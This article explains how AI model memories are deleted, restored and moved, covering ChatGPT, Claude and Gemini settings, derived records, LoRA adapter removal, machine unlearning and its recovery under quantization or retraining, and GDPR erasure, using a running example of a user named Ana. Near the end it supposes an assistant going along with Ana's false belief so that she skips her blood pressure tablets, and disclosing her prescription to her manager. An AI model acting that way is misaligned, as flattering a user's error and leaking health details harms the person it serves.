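Gemini deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Temporary chats don't appear in the history, but OpenAI keeps a copy for up to 30 days and Google for up to 72 hours. Court orders can extend any of these periods, as one did for ChatGPT in the New York Times case.

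### Why a deleted memory can come back

Suppose Ana opens her memory page and deletes "Ana manages her blood pressure with a supplement". The chat in which she wrote "The capsules do the job now" is still in her history. When the background process next goes through her chats, it may find that sentence and write the same memory again. If m is the deleted entry and H_u is her chat history, the next update is

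M_u ← update(M_u without m, H_u)

and the result can contain m for as long as something in H_u supports it.

OpenAI therefore tells users to remove a fact everywhere it appears, including the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If 20 chats hint at Ana's old diet and she has a 95 percent chance of spotting each one, she has a 36 percent chance of finding them all (0.95²⁰). Switching memory off and on again doesn't help, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes it refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. This option suits a painful subject better than a medical error, because an error that comes up less often could be harder to notice.

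A provider could keep a list of deleted items and block the process from writing them again, but the list would have to contain some version of what the user wanted deleted. A correction may work better for Ana, because telling ChatGPT that she eats meat again gives the process a newer statement that contradicts the old ones. However, the tests of stale memories showed that systems often keep both.

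Deletion works differently on Claude, where memories remain after the chats they came from are deleted, so Ana has to delete the entry as well as the chat. An older version that some organizations still use updates its summary within 24 hours of a deletion. According to Anthropic, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health by default. If Ana has turned on the setting that allows this so that Claude remembers her allergy, turning it off removes every sensitive item already saved, including both the allergy and the supplement error. Turning it back on wouldn't recover the allergy, because Claude doesn't go back and save earlier statements.

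In early 2026, users who wanted to stop Gemini from using information from a connected app had to delete all chats containing it and disconnect the app, according to Google. If Ana only deleted the chats, Gemini could find her pharmacy receipt in her email again. If she only disconnected the app, Gemini could still use what it had said about the receipt in a past chat. If she deleted the email itself, Gemini's answers might take days to change. Explicit instructions, such as Google's example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", would have to be edited or deleted separately by hand.

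### Copies of copies

A memory system also writes new memories from old ones, so a deleted fact can survive in an overlooked record. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) ran a memory system on a standard set of long conversations, and the system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages, about one for every three. Deleted text also stayed in unused parts of the database, in search indexes and in backups. Mem0 copied the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

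Most research on forgetting doesn't address complete deletion. Among the memory systems surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), the usual method is decay, which makes old records less likely to come up in a search. A decayed record is still stored, and the right question can retrieve it. Other systems let users delete an entry they can see but keep the summaries made from it.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of deletion, which covers the matching content and everything the system derived from it. This requires the system to track which records each new record came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a simple version of the problem. After the source is deleted, a model can sometimes recover the information from a derived record, and removing the known derived records prevents this. But the benchmark is a best case because it has a complete history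 of how records were derived. In a real store, a summary can repeat a detail from an older summary without any link between them.

Deleting every descendant can also remove too much. Suppose the system had merged Ana's diet with her request for shoes without leather into "Ana avoids animal products". Deleting everything derived from her diet would also delete the stored preference about shoes. It would be better to rewrite the merged line from the remaining sources, which for text takes one more call to a language model.

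### Going back to an earlier memory

Users have few ways to restore an earlier memory. ChatGPT's saved memories have a version history on some plans, but nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore a deleted chat. Resetting Claude's memory is also permanent, while pausing it keeps the old memories without using them. A user who only wants to see how the assistant behaves without memory is better off pausing memory than resetting it.

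According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Ana can make a backup by asking Claude to write out its memories word for word and saving the text. Loading the text again doesn't exactly restore the old state, because Claude selects the key information and may leave some of it out.

The ability to restore memory conflicts to some extent with the ability to delete it. If a provider can bring back last month's memory, the provider still holds whatever Ana has deleted since then. Mem0's history table is useful for someone who deletes a line by mistake, but bad for someone who wants the line gone.

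### Removing an adapter, and removing one fact from it

A LoRA adapter kept in a separate file is as easy to remove as a profile. The adapted layer uses W₀ + (α/r)BA, and removing the second term restores W₀ exactly. If the provider has merged the adapter into the base weights, it needs either a saved copy of W₀ or the matrices B and A, from which it can compute and subtract (α/r)BA with small rounding errors. It would normally have W₀, because every other user needs it. Similarly, OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because it still had the previous model.

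Without the adapter, Ana no longer gets answers shaped by her old diet or her old belief, but she also loses the style it had learned. Removing only the two errors is harder because training mixes all her messages into the same numbers. Suppose a provider trains her adapter φ in twelve steps, one for each month of chats, as ProTTT does with its chunks. The final adapter is

φ₁₂ = φ₀ − η Σ ∇L(month t; φ_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to 12

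If she praised the supplement only in month 8, the provider could not remove all of the remark's effects by cancelling that month's term. The terms for months 9 to 12 depend on the adapter's state at the start of each month, which month 8 had already changed, so they too would have been different without her remark.

To remove the remark exactly, the provider has to go back to φ₇ and repeat the last five steps without it. This is feasible for one person's adapter. Twelve monthly copies at 8.4 MB each take about 100 MB, and in the tests by Tan and colleagues, training a whole personal adapter took about 20 seconds. The same copies would let Ana return to an earlier state. However, the provider has to keep all her other messages to retrain on them, and find every message that expresses the belief.

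*U-CAN* (2026), a study of recommendation systems built on language models, likewise treats retraining on the remaining data as the gold standard but says that doing so for each deletion request is often impractical. That is certainly true of models that many users share.

### Shared weights and machine unlearning

Some methods for making personal adapters, such as PLUME and Profile-to-PEFT, depend on shared weights trained on many people's data. If Ana's history was part of that data, deleting her private matrix or generated adapter leaves the shared weights unchanged. Her influence on them is probably tiny among a million users, but it may be larger if she is unusual.

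The provider could retrain the shared part without her data. Training the Profile-to-PEFT hypernetwork took less than a day, so a company could collect deletion requests and retrain once a month. Retraining a large base model that often would cost far too much. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already in progress.

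Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a model forget data without retraining it from scratch. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the remaining data. Developers usually train the model a little more to make it worse on the text it should forget while keeping it good at everything else. A model can pass a test of unlearning and still retain the knowledge in a recoverable form.

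Storing a model's weights less precisely can bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Developers often do this, which is called quantization, to fit a model on a phone. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with standard methods, more than 99.9 percent of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. In some settings, over 80 percent of the "forgotten" knowledge came back.

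Newer unlearning methods withstand quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of deleted material at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models performed somewhat worse in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results, although it also presents its method as robust. After 4-bit quantization, the model's score for remembering facts from the deleted material fell by 5.4 points on a books test but rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8, on a news test.

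Further training can also bring deleted knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that most unlearning methods change a model's internal representations mainly along a few dominant directions, and later training easily reverses those changes. The paper's method targets weaker directions and resists recovery better. In these tests, someone deliberately retrains the model. A personal assistant that keeps learning from Ana's chats about her blood pressure might recover deleted knowledge by accident, though nobody seems to have tested that.

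*FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that a rapid stream of unlearning requests can damage a model well beyond the material it was supposed to forget. The paper describes this as an attack, but a provider could face the same problem if it honored requests from thousands of ordinary users one at a time.

These studies mostly removed books, news or hazardous knowledge from shared models, rather than one person's belief from a personal adapter. A provider that can delete Ana's own adapter and train a new one has little reason to rely on unlearning.

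### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain situations, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on and the company has no other legal ground to keep the data. The right has exceptions, including for legal claims. Loomba and Leong also point to the GDPR's right to rectification and a similar right to correction in California. Ana could use these rights to have a wrong memory corrected while keeping the rest.

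These rights are fairly easy to apply to a memory store, where a company can find and delete a row. A personal adapter is nearly as simple if the company deletes all of it. Shared weights are harder, because the right covers them only if they contain personal data. A hypernetwork might pass the European regulators' test of anonymity for most users. If it failed, the company could try unlearning, but the model would be unlikely to pass if the data could be recovered after quantization. The company would then have to retrain or delete the model, as the British regulator's draft guidance anticipates.

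### Taking the memory elsewhere

Ana might prefer to move to another company's assistant. Sanglaji's *Make the switch* announced Gemini's import tools on March 26, 2026. With one, Ana transfers a summary by pasting a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant and copying the reply back into Gemini. The other transfers her full chat history as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. At launch, the tools weren't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Thurrott's *Google Makes it Easier to Switch to Gemini* notes that they leave out project files and images made with the old assistant.

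The old assistant generates the summary, so the summary can omit things or get them wrong, and it includes any errors in the memory. If Ana hasn't corrected those errors, Gemini will receive the false information that she is vegetarian and treats her blood pressure with a supplement. Anthropic's version of the prompt helps a little by asking for the date of each memory, the user's own words where possible, and any corrections the user has made. Ana should still read the text before pasting it, since she can fix both lines in a minute.

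A full history preserves her exact words, but it also gives the new assistant every old remark that could lead it to the same wrong conclusions. Gemini users can delete all the chats from one imported file at once, so an import is easier to undo than months of separate conversations.

Imports can also lose important information. Claude's memory is designed to focus on work, and Anthropic warns that it may drop imported personal details. It might keep Ana's writing style but lose her allergy, so she should check for the allergy first. Moving also creates a second copy of her data, because the old company keeps its copy until she deletes it there. Google may use imported chats to train its models.

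An adapter can't move in this way. If its matrix A expects 4,096 numbers and the new model's layers produce 5,120, the multiplication isn't possible. Even if the sizes match, the numbers mean different things in the two models. Ana would have to export her chats and have the new provider train another adapter, if it offers that service. Her memories carry over when her present provider replaces its base model, but they may affect the new model differently, so the provider should repeat the tests with and without them.

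### What deletion can't reach

Some effects of personalization are outside the assistant, and deleting its memory doesn't undo them. If the assistant told Ana's manager about her prescription, the manager will still know. Apps that received her details from Gemini keep them under their own rules. An agent that stopped reminding her to refill her tablets may have changed a calendar or canceled an order, and somebody has to reverse each action separately.

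Ana may also have skipped her tablets for weeks because her assistant went along with her belief. Correcting its memory improves its next answer but doesn't make up for any doses she missed, and she should tell her doctor about them. Her old chats may be the best record of when she stopped and what the assistant told her, so she should save a copy before deleting them.
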